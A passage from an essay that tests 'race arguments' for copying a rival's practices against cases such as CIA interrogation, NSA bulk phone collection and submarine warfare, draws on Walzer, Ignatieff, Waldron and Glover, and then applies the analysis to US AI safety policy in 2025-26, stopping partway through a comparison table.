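The Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out that SERE instructors were not interrogators. They trained Americans to withhold reliable information, so they had no experience of getting it from anyone. The committee concluded that using SERE techniques in interrogations was "inconsistent with the goal of collecting accurate intelligence information". This is a good reason to doubt that the techniques work, but it doesn't prove that they fail. A method that makes an innocent man invent a plot might also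 make a guilty one reveal a real plot, and interrogators can sometimes check what they hear against other evidence.

A second inquiry, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), examined the results of a CIA programme that held at least 119 people and used what the agency called "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. The committee's staff studied 20 cases that the agency had presented as successes. The study's first finding, quoted in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, was that the techniques were "not an effective means of acquiring intelligence or gaining cooperation from detainees".

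The case of Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first important prisoner, supports this finding. In April 2002, FBI agents questioned him by ordinary methods, and he told them that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that August, but he never provided the details it wanted about future attacks on the United States. But one prisoner is a small sample, and he may not have known of any future attacks.

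The CIA (2013) replied to the committee's study before its public release. It maintained that the programme had produced unique intelligence, and complained that the investigators had relied on documents without interviewing anyone. Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014) reports that the agency disagreed with the committee about 18 of the 20 cases. Republican members of the committee published a dissent of more than 100 pages. The Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee* (2015) cites an article in which former heads of the agency argued that the interrogations had saved lives.

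But in its reply, the CIA also conceded that it had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and that contractors who had helped design them had also judged their effectiveness. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence in other ways, and said that the answer "is and will forever remain unknowable".

If that is right, the CIA cannot show that the techniques were needed in any case, even though the committee cannot prove that they were useless in every case. The CIA's problem is more serious for a race argument, because people who want to drop a rule against cruelty need evidence that doing so will achieve something lawful methods would not, and the CIA did not collect any.

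The harms are easier to identify. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, said there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical weapons. The American government used his claim in its case for invading Iraq, and he later said he had made it up to stop the abuse. At Guantánamo, interrogators deprived Mohammed al-Qahtani of sleep for weeks and threatened him with dogs. The official who oversaw the military trials said in 2009 that she had refused to send his case to trial because his treatment amounted to torture.

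### Bulk phone records

After the attacks of 2001, the government also dropped a restraint on surveillance at home. The National Security Agency began to collect the phone records of huge numbers of Americans, most of whom were not suspected of anything. The records included the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Officials argued that they could not otherwise find terrorists' contacts inside the country quickly enough.

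In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reported on the programme after examining the cases that officials cited as successes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

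Officials also argued that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned a house in Yemen from San Diego. The National Security Agency was already monitoring the house but did not realise he was calling from California. The board answered that the government could have used its existing powers to get the records of calls to that number without the programme, and that the agencies' main failure had been not sharing what they knew.

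Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of the report. One of them, Rachel Brand, thought the majority had defined success too narrowly, because records that rule out a domestic connection to a foreign plot can save investigators time when it matters. She is right that counting foiled attacks would miss this benefit, but it is much smaller than the one officials claimed when they said the programme prevented attacks. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

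### Submarines against Japan

Copying an enemy's method worked far better in the Pacific war. The rules of naval warfare in 1914 required a submarine crew to stop a merchant ship and see to the safety of the people on board before sinking it. In February 1917 Germany began sinking ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff had calculated that this would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. President Wilson called the campaign "a warfare against mankind", and the United States entered the war in April, largely because of the sinkings. Britain organised its ships into convoys and survived.

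The United States later signed agreements that restated the old rule. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

The method was very effective. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey of 1946, Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added about 4 million. It lost 8.9 million tons, about 55 percent of it to submarines. Japan imported most of its oil and much of its food and raw materials, so its factories and armed forces ran short of almost everything. The United States lost 52 submarines and about 3,500 men. Its losses would have been greater under the old rule, since a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked being fired on by an armed merchant ship and gave the ship time to radio for help.

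This is good evidence that dropping a restraint can bring a large advantage. It is weaker evidence that the rival was ahead, because Japan was not winning by this method. Its commanders preferred to use their submarines against warships. The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that American officers were considering unrestricted warfare before Pearl Harbor. They chose it mainly because Japan was an island nation that depended on shipping. Japan also made it easier by not organising a proper convoy system until late 1943. Germany had used the same method against Britain without winning either world war, so the results depended heavily on the enemy.

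The restraint did protect a right Americans had fought for in 1917, that of neutral ships and civilian crews to travel safely. Few neutral ships sailed in Japanese waters, although American submarines sank several Soviet ships by mistake. The harm to civilians was much greater. Many thousands of Japanese merchant sailors died, as did thousands of Allied prisoners whom Japan was moving in unmarked ships. The practice also helped Admiral Dönitz's defence at Nuremberg. But it ended with the war and did not weaken free speech or the courts in the United States, so it damaged American institutions much less than secret programmes such as COINTELPRO did.

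### Refusing to match the Soviet Union in biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country had run a programme since the Second World War and had stocks of several agents, including anthrax, which it destroyed in the early 1970s. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. They also thought that giving up biological weapons served American interests, because the weapons are cheap, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal gains little from them and loses a good deal if poorer countries get them.

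The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. By the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked on it, and they prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Anyone who made a race argument for keeping the American programme would have been right that the Soviet Union was ahead. Its lead was large and lasted about two decades.

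The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little from its lead. It is not known to have used these weapons against the United States or won a concession with them, and it could not easily threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having. An American stockpile would not have removed the Soviet advantage, because people exposed to anthrax need vaccines and antibiotics, and Nixon's policy still allowed research on those. The policy did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop, however. Some Soviet officials apparently believed the American renunciation was a trick, and such distrust can sustain a security dilemma even after one side disarms.

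Refusal still carried a risk. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme, and in a major war soldiers and civilians might have faced diseases for which their government had few vaccines ready. No such war came, so nobody knows how great the harm would have been. Nixon could accept this risk because the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads. A country with no other way to deter an attack would have had more to lose by doing the same.

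## When could copying a rival be justified?

People who agree that a rival's method works can still disagree about whether to use it. Some think certain acts are wrong even when they succeed, while others think only results matter, as long as one counts all the harms. Most writers on the subject fall between these views and differ mainly over how serious the danger must be to justify copying a rival, and who should judge the danger.

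### Values endangered and values violated

The last step of a race argument is that the protected value will survive. This means different things for different practices, because some only endanger the value, while others violate it as soon as anyone uses them. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it only endangered privacy, by setting up a secret agency that might later invade it. But when a CIA officer steamed open a letter, he violated the writer's privacy at once, and would have done so even if the CIA had stopped opening mail the next day.

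Safeguards such as courts, inspectors and sunset clauses can make a dangerous practice less likely to do damage. They can also reduce the number of violations, but any that remain are still violations. An official who promises to torture only one prisoner, under close supervision, is still proposing torture. When the practice is itself a violation, the argument's last step is partly false even with safeguards, and defenders of the practice have to explain why some violation is acceptable.

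Many practices both violate a value and endanger it. Detention without trial, for example, violates the detainee's liberty and endangers everyone else's. Whether a practice violates a value also depends on how a side describes that value. A country that opens some people's letters can still have privacy if privacy is a feature of the society as a whole, but it has already violated privacy if each person has a right to it.

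### Dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that an act could be right and still leave the person who did it guilty of a wrong. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Bombs hidden in apartment buildings are due to explode within a day, and the police have caught a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it anyway. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order, but had committed a moral crime by doing so.

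Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would say that if torture really had the best expected results, the politician did nothing wrong. Some add that it is useful for him to feel guilty, since people who expect to feel guilty won't break rules lightly. Walzer replied that this feeling would not last in anyone who accepted the explanation, because someone who thinks a rule is only a useful guideline has no reason to feel guilty after breaking it for a good reason. He also pointed out that people who break moral rules usually offer excuses as well as justifications, which suggests that they think the rule still applies. Their excuses are good evidence of how they feel, but don't prove that they are guilty.

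The example does little to show whether a real race argument is sound, because Walzer built the threat and the deadline into it, and readers tend to assume that the torture will work. His contribution is the idea that officials may owe something to the people they harm even if all five steps hold. He was drawn to Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who accept execution as the penalty for killing, because it makes the audience think about what punishment would fit the crime. But he saw that "no one provides the punishment" when politicians break moral rules for reasons of state.

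American practice has mostly supported his view. In 1980 a jury convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of approving illegal searches of the homes of people connected with the Weather Underground, a group that had carried out bombings. The judge only fined them, and President Reagan pardoned them the next year, saying they had acted on principle.

### Supreme emergency

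Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains. He held that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in what he called a supreme emergency. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* sets out three conditions for this exception. The state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose the war, and defeat must bring a catastrophe, such as the massacre or enslavement of its people.

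Walzer's example was Britain after the fall of France in 1940. Nazi Germany controlled most of western Europe, and Britain could attack Germany directly only with bombers. They flew at night and could not hit factories reliably, so they bombed cities. Walzer thought this might have been excusable while a German victory was close. The Past's *War Classics* summarises his view that the excuse no longer held once Germany was in retreat and clearly going to lose. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after 1942, when the danger of a German victory had largely passed.

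These conditions are much stricter than the first step of a race argument, which requires only that the rival threaten something valuable. None of the CIA and FBI's Cold War programmes would meet them. Even Walzer's own example may fail the third step, that the practice would remove the rival's advantage. In 1941 a British government study of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The bombing did little to weaken Germany that year. Walzer could answer that even a small chance of preventing a Nazi victory was worth a great deal, and that British leaders had few other options. This answer is reasonable, but it means that those leaders risked other people's lives on a plan that was unlikely to work.

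Critics have asked whether the exception can stay narrow. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, considers whether an enemy could also invoke it. Only a victim of aggression may do so, which should rule out a country like Nazi Germany, but few governments admit to being the aggressor. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends the doctrine as tightly limited.

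Walzer's view of nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with that defence. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes how Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence, although it rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. Walzer thought the nuclear standoff had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. He may have been right about deterrence, since threatening to kill people is less bad than killing them. But an exception for emergencies does little to limit what states may do if the emergency lasts for decades, and Cold War officials could have used the same reasoning to defend much else.

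### Reprisals

Many people in Britain first thought of the bombing of German cities as a reprisal for the bombing of their own. In the law of war, a reprisal is an act that would normally be illegal, which a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Lawyers have long accepted that some reprisals are lawful, on these conditions:

- The enemy must have committed a serious violation first.
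- The aim must be to make the enemy obey the law again. Revenge does not count.
- Milder steps, including a warning, must have failed or have no prospect of success.
- The response must be in proportion to the violation.
- The decision must come from a high level of government.
- The reprisal must end when the enemy complies.

An international tribunal applied several of these conditions in 1928. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a frontier post in Angola, had killed three Germans after a misunderstanding. Portugal was still neutral, but German troops from the neighbouring colony attacked several of its posts. Germany called this a reprisal. The tribunal rejected that claim because Portugal had broken no law, Germany had not first asked for redress, and the attacks were far out of proportion to the incident.

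The conditions for a lawful reprisal, like the race argument, require a last resort, but the purpose is different. Someone who makes a race argument wants to gain what the rival has gained by ignoring a rule. A reprisal is meant to make the rival follow the rule again, so the state has to say what would end the reprisal. Most race arguments contain no such promise, and the CIA, for example, never offered to stop opening letters if the Soviet Union stopped.

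Even so, reprisals have a poor record. In October 1942, Germany chained more than a thousand Allied prisoners after finding orders to tie the hands of captured Germans. Britain and Canada chained a similar number of German prisoners, and Germany responded by chaining more. The two Allies stopped in December, but Germany continued for most of 1943. Each side usually thinks the other started it. Germany, for example, named its flying bombs after the German word for retaliation.

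Governments have therefore agreed to ban reprisals against some groups of people. A 1929 convention protected prisoners of war, which made the chaining unlawful. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 added civilians in enemy hands, and a protocol of 1977 extended the ban to reprisal attacks on any enemy civilians. The United States has not ratified that protocol, and Britain reserved a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians.

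### The lesser evil

The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff tried to turn ideas like Walzer's into rules for democracies fighting terrorism. In *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, the first chapter of his book *The Lesser Evil* (2004), he argued that a government may sometimes have to do wrong to prevent something worse, but must go on calling it wrong. He proposed six tests for a coercive measure:

1. Does it respect individual dignity? Torture and extrajudicial execution always fail.
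2. Is the departure from existing legal standards really necessary?
3. Will it make citizens safer in the long run?
4. Have less coercive measures failed?
5. Can legislators and judges examine it openly, either beforehand or soon afterwards?
6. Does it respect international obligations and the considered views of allies?

The third and fourth tests correspond closely to two steps of the race argument, that the practice would work and that no less harmful response would be enough. The first two help protect the value at stake. None of the tests directly measures the size of the threat, but Ignatieff expected open debate to expose exaggeration. His main reason for requiring debate was that people can justify anything if they only have to justify it to themselves. The officials who opened Americans' mail for twenty years had to justify it only to themselves. He thought the detention of nearly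 five thousand foreigners in the United States after September 2001 failed his standards, since none turned out to merit a terrorism charge.

Ignatieff's tests would forbid the politician in Walzer's story to order torture. He cited the Israeli Supreme Court's 1999 ruling that an interrogator might plead necessity at a trial but that the government could not rely on that plea to authorise force. Forbidding torture is in tension with another claim in the chapter, that either "we fight evil with evil or we succumb," because if succumbing is the alternative, it is not obvious why torture should be ruled out. His answer seems to be that a democracy that tortures has lost what it was defending. In *The Lesser Evil*, a review of the book, Garrard describes the underlying worry that a democracy's attempts to defend itself may defeat their own purpose.

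A critic writing for the History News Network objected to the word "evil", doubting that a measure is wrong at all if a country really needs it to defend itself. The word may still be useful, because people who think they are doing wrong have a reason to keep looking for alternatives. But calling a measure evil is easy, and Doolittle's panel called its own philosophy repugnant and recommended it anyway. Ignatieff's requirement that officials defend their measures before people who can stop them is a stronger safeguard. That requirement is hard to apply to secret work, for which he would accept closed hearings as long as the decision to keep something secret was public.

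### Liberty and security

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, argued that governments should have wide latitude in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess their security policy. They described a frontier of policies that give the most security for each level of liberty. A government on this frontier cannot increase either without reducing the other. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) called the existence of such a frontier "unassailable".

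A government may not be on the frontier, however. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* criticises Posner and Vermeule for assuming that American policy had little slack left, meaning chances to improve security without reducing liberty. On the frontier, where no slack is left, the fourth step of a race argument, that no less harmful response would do, is true by definition. A government off the frontier can give up liberty and gain no security, as seems to have happened with the bulk collection of phone records, which stopped no known attack on the United States.

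Posner and Vermeule had a better argument, which was that the executive branch is no more likely to err in a crisis than at other times, while courts are more likely to, because judges know less about the threat and act slowly. Eisenhower's experience gives this some support. In the late 1950s he had secret photographs of Soviet airfields and judged Soviet strength better than his critics in Congress did. But the officials who ran Operation CHAOS also had secret information, and they kept the programme going after finding little sign of foreign control. Better information helps only if the people who have it are willing to act on it. One reviewer of *Terror in the Balance* wanted judges to check that an action is reasonable, as they do with other government agencies. That would leave officials a good deal of freedom while still making them give reasons.

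In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, Waldron (2010) objected to the whole idea of balancing liberty against security. He wrote that it has a "treacherous logic" because it starts with easy cases and moves on to very different ones. When everyone takes off their shoes at an airport, each passenger gives up a little freedom and gets a little safety. But when an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, the men lose freedom so that other people can feel safe. Some people even lose their safety, as when London police looking for bombers in July 2005 shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician.

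A race argument for copying a rival has to address whose freedom will survive. The FBI's COINTELPRO program left most Americans as free to speak as before, so a claim that free speech survived it would be true on average but false for the people whose marriages and jobs the FBI tried to destroy. Elections are a weak remedy because most voters benefit from such practices without being harmed by them. Rights are supposed to limit what a majority can ask of a few people, so Jeremy Waldron thought it a mistake to trade them off like other interests.

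The usual reply is that rights are worth nothing to people who aren't safe. Waldron (2009) took up this argument in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*. He accepted that greater danger could justify rethinking some rights, but he thought lawmakers had made others, such as the right not to be tortured, absolute because they knew frightened people would want to reconsider them. His objection to burdening some people for the sake of others can't rule out every such policy, since many people accept conscription and quarantine. But it does show that a government owes a stronger justification when the people burdened are few, unpopular or unable to vote.

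### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who make race arguments often add that the rival will use the method anyway, so refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but reasons that another applicant will take the job if he refuses. Glover noted that a hired killer could say the same. Most people would not take that argument seriously from a killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only consequences count.

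Glover answered by looking for consequences that the scientist has ignored. If the scientist refuses the job, he can do more useful research, and his refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts while privately disapproving, he may get used to deceiving people. Actions can also influence later actions, which influence still more, a process that Glover called a spiral. Glover admitted that these effects are sometimes too small to matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) showed that such calculations can get complicated, because whoever takes the job leaves another one for somebody else to fill.

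The excuse is weaker in a contest between states than in Glover's example. Only one scientist gets the job, so his refusal does not change the number of people doing the work. But if the United States copies a Soviet method, both countries use it and more people suffer. The American biological weapons programme, for example, would not have replaced the Soviet one. The excuse has more force where only one side can win, as when scientists feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. Glover also warned against the opposite mistake of asking only what would happen if everyone refused. A country that disarms because the world would be better if all countries did may be the only one to do so, and be destroyed.

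Another part of Glover's paper helps in judging gradual damage. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover thought that each bandit was responsible for his share of the total. Officials who each add a few names to a watch list are responsible in the same way. An official's assurance that the protected value will survive one measure offers little comfort if many other officials are giving the same assurance.

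Some people would refuse to copy a rival even if their refusal made no difference. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover discussed this view as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist, who said that a person could at least refuse to take part in a lie. Kennan's late opposition to covert action was partly of this kind.

### A break-even calculation

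Some of these disagreements are easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, purely as an illustration. Value a victory with the protected value intact at 1, and defeat at 0. A side that does not copy its rival wins with probability p0. Copying raises this to p1. The practice persists after the contest with probability q, and if it persists, it destroys a share d of the protected value. Copying then has an expected value of p1(1 − qd), so it pays only if

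p1(1 − qd) > p0.

Suppose that copying a rival's practice raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. The practice has a 50 percent chance of persisting, and if it persists, it destroys 40 percent of the value of winning. The expected loss is therefore 20 percent, so the expected value of copying is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.5 for not copying. The side should not copy, even though copying makes it more likely to win.

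| Case | p0 | p1 | q | d | Value of copying | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | No |
| A check halves q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.54 | Yes |
| The same check, but the rival matches the move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.45 | No |
| A side that is losing, no check | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Yes |
| A side that is winning, no check | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 | No |

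A check such as a sunset clause can make copying worthwhile, but only if the check works. If the rival's response cancels the gain, copying can't leave a side better off, and it leaves that side worse off unless the expected damage is zero. In the last two cases, copying adds the same ten points to the chance of winning, but it is worthwhile only for the losing side, which has less to lose. This somewhat supports Walzer's view that a state close to defeat may do things that others may not. It also gives officials a motive to describe their own side as losing.

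The fourth step is to compare copying with other responses. If an alliance or a better defence would raise the chance of winning to 0.55 and do no damage, it would beat copying even with the check.

The sum counts damage only if the practice persists, but a practice that violates a value does harm from its first use, even if the side that adopts it goes on to lose. Subtracting just 0.05 for this harm would reduce the second case from 0.54 to 0.49, and copying would no longer be the better choice. The sum also leaves out harm to third parties, such as the strangers whom the CIA drugged or the merchant sailors who died in the submarine war against Japan. Someone who thinks some rights may never be traded would not put a number on them. She would rule out any practice that violated them and use the sum, if at all, to choose among the rest.

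It also treats every defeat as equally bad. If defeat meant conquest and mass murder, one might value it at −1. Copying without a check would then be worth 0.08 and not copying 0, so the first case in the table would pass. If defeat meant losing influence over a distant government, one might value it at 0.5. Not copying would then be worth 0.75, and copying only 0.74 even with the check. When the CIA sent poison to the Congo, the United States risked the milder kind of defeat, but officials defended such operations as if they were preventing the conquest of America.

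## How is the argument used to loosen AI safety?

In AI, the rival is usually China, and the restraint is usually a safety test, a state law or a company's promise not to do something. China's government regulates AI quite strictly in some respects, so dropping one of these restraints does not obviously make a country more like China. But American officials and companies say they are defending freedom and the rule of law, and dropping laws or published promises removes some of the few means Americans have of holding AI companies to account.

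### Earlier versions about privacy

Some of the first race arguments about AI concerned privacy. In March 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, safety or efficiency. The next month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told American senators that companies should get special consent before using face recognition but still needed room to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

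In a 2019 presentation on Chinese technology, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress had created to advise the government, called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained the slides. Chinese police were buying huge numbers of cameras, which gave Chinese companies income and data to train their systems. Although the commission accepted that China was gaining from mass surveillance, in its final report in 2021 it condemned the practice and asked for stronger privacy safeguards in the United States.

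These claims were at least specific enough that anyone who doubted them could compare American and Chinese face recognition products. Most later arguments about AI safety are vaguer about what China gains.

### Speeches, plans and state laws

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He said foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". But he also said that the United States was the leader in AI, and he credited this to light regulation. He was therefore arguing that new rules would make America lose its lead, not that China has an advantage America must match. His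 main examples of harmful rules were European laws on online content and privacy. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, an objection that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

That July the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. Its introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with comments, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The *AI Action Plan* page on the government's AI website promises "economic and security benefits" instead. The main text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It tells agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to reconsider the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against AI companies.

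The plan is more supportive of safety research than Vance's speech was. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. It calls for the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on keeping AI systems under control and on interpretability, meaning methods for finding out why a model produced a given answer. It also calls for better tests of AI models and plans for responding when systems fail. The reason is partly competitive. The armed forces will get more out of systems whose behaviour they can predict, so safety work does not always slow a country down.

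The drafters did claim that China had rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated, and that adversaries had collected more scientific data. They proposed improving the American grid, partly by loosening environmental reviews, and building better data collections while protecting privacy and civil liberties. They did not claim that China was gaining anything from weaker safety rules.

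Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, gave the clearest account of what Americans would lose in his September 2025 article *Will AI's Future be American?*, which warned of "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". His bill would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstructed their AI products, provided they limited the risks and reported unexpected incidents. He also opposed state AI laws, arguing that existing laws on injury, fraud and consumer protection already covered AI. But the Chinese advantage he described was a centrally directed national plan to put AI into 90 percent of the economy, and waiving American rules does nothing to match that. His best evidence for waivers came from Britain, where he said a similar scheme had helped many more stroke patients recover their independence. If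 so, that is a reason to offer waivers whatever China does. Lawfare made the related point that many of Cruz's arguments would support deregulating AI in general.

State laws became the main target. In the July plan, the White House proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. In November, President Trump called for a single federal standard in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Axios, *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*, 2025). He said that China would otherwise easily catch up. Several Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, opposed blocking the states.

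In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to cut off some broadband funding to states with onerous ones. He objected that fifty sets of rules were hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some laws pushed companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reached beyond the state's borders. Only the first objection has much to do with speed, and a strict federal law would fix that problem as well as a weak one. Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" federal law, though he wanted it to leave in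 place state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years rather than permanently, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December the Democrat, Lori Trahan, had a revised bill that would not override stronger state laws, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

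### The Hegseth memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, one of three coordinated memoranda described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The text, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, contains the most direct race argument of any of these documents. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that staff had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". His instructions included these:

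- Staff should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- The armed forces should be able to use the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Anyone who refuses the department's AI office a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a term that soon led to a dispute with one supplier.

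Hegseth had some reason to be impatient. AI companies release new models every few months, and a military approval process can take longer. Soldiers can die because a useful tool arrived late, and a safety review limited to the harm the tool might do leaves out those deaths.

Hegseth gave no evidence that the risks of delay are larger. He named no rival in the memorandum and wrote that the United States should "build on its lead", so he did not claim that anyone else had an advantage. A classified annex may contain more. He also assumed that the armed forces must trade alignment for speed, which often isn't true. A commander gains little by receiving a system early if it attacks the wrong target. Drafting a supply report with an unreliable model is a tolerable risk, but using one to choose targets is much more dangerous. Hegseth applied the same rule to both, and his projects ranged from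 office work to what he called "kill chain execution".

Hegseth's instruction to approach risk as if at war has no obvious end, because there is no actual war for a peace treaty to conclude. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, by contrast, was tied to a rebellion, and opponents could say when the rebellion was over.

The board cannot waive statutes, but many of the Pentagon's rules on AI are its own policies. One directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On a literal reading, the board could waive this directive. Hegseth did not say he wanted it to, and the directive already allowed a senior official to skip the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Six months earlier, the White House had told the Pentagon in its plan to keep refining its guidance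 on responsible AI. Hegseth instead ordered staff to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

### What companies told the government

OpenAI and Google wrote to the White House in March 2025 in response to its request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. President Trump had already made American "dominance" in AI the official goal, so the companies had good reason to present what they wanted as a way to beat China. Their letters are better evidence of what they thought would persuade the government than of what their executives privately believed.

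OpenAI made the more complete argument. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that American AI "built on democratic principles" had to prevail over authoritarian AI. He then listed China's advantages. Its government could gather money, energy and talent quickly. Other advantages came from American law. Legislators had proposed 781 state AI laws that year, and these would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He also expected Chinese companies to ignore copyright when they trained their models.

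Lehane proposed protecting companies from liability if they volunteered to share information and test their models with the federal government. This protection would include exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. But one of the democratic principles on Lehane's own list was that developers should follow common-sense safety standards and be "held accountable when they don't". Protection from liability makes a company less accountable, so the proposal weakens part of what he said OpenAI was defending. Lehane could answer that federal experts understand these risks better than state legislators do, but that is a stronger reason to put a federal agency in charge of the rules than to make them voluntary.

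OpenAI used even stronger language about copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025) quotes the company's warning that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data and American ones cannot rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company's legal position was defensible, but that OpenAI had all but declared "the authoritarians will conquer us" unless it got its way.

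Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was milder. Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and ignored how bad regulation could harm the country's innovation and competitiveness. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. But it also asked the government to keep its existing risk guidelines for AI in national security, including limits on use, and to work with allies on standards for dangerous capabilities. Google therefore wanted fewer rules for developers but accepted rules for the military and intelligence agencies, the kind of rules Hegseth wanted to remove.

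The table sets the main texts against the five steps of the argument.

| Text | What the rival threatens | What advantage it has | How loosening would help | Would a milder step do? | Why the value would survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris speech, Vance | Free speech and privacy | None stated; America leads | Asserted | Not discussed | A promise not to restrict free speech |
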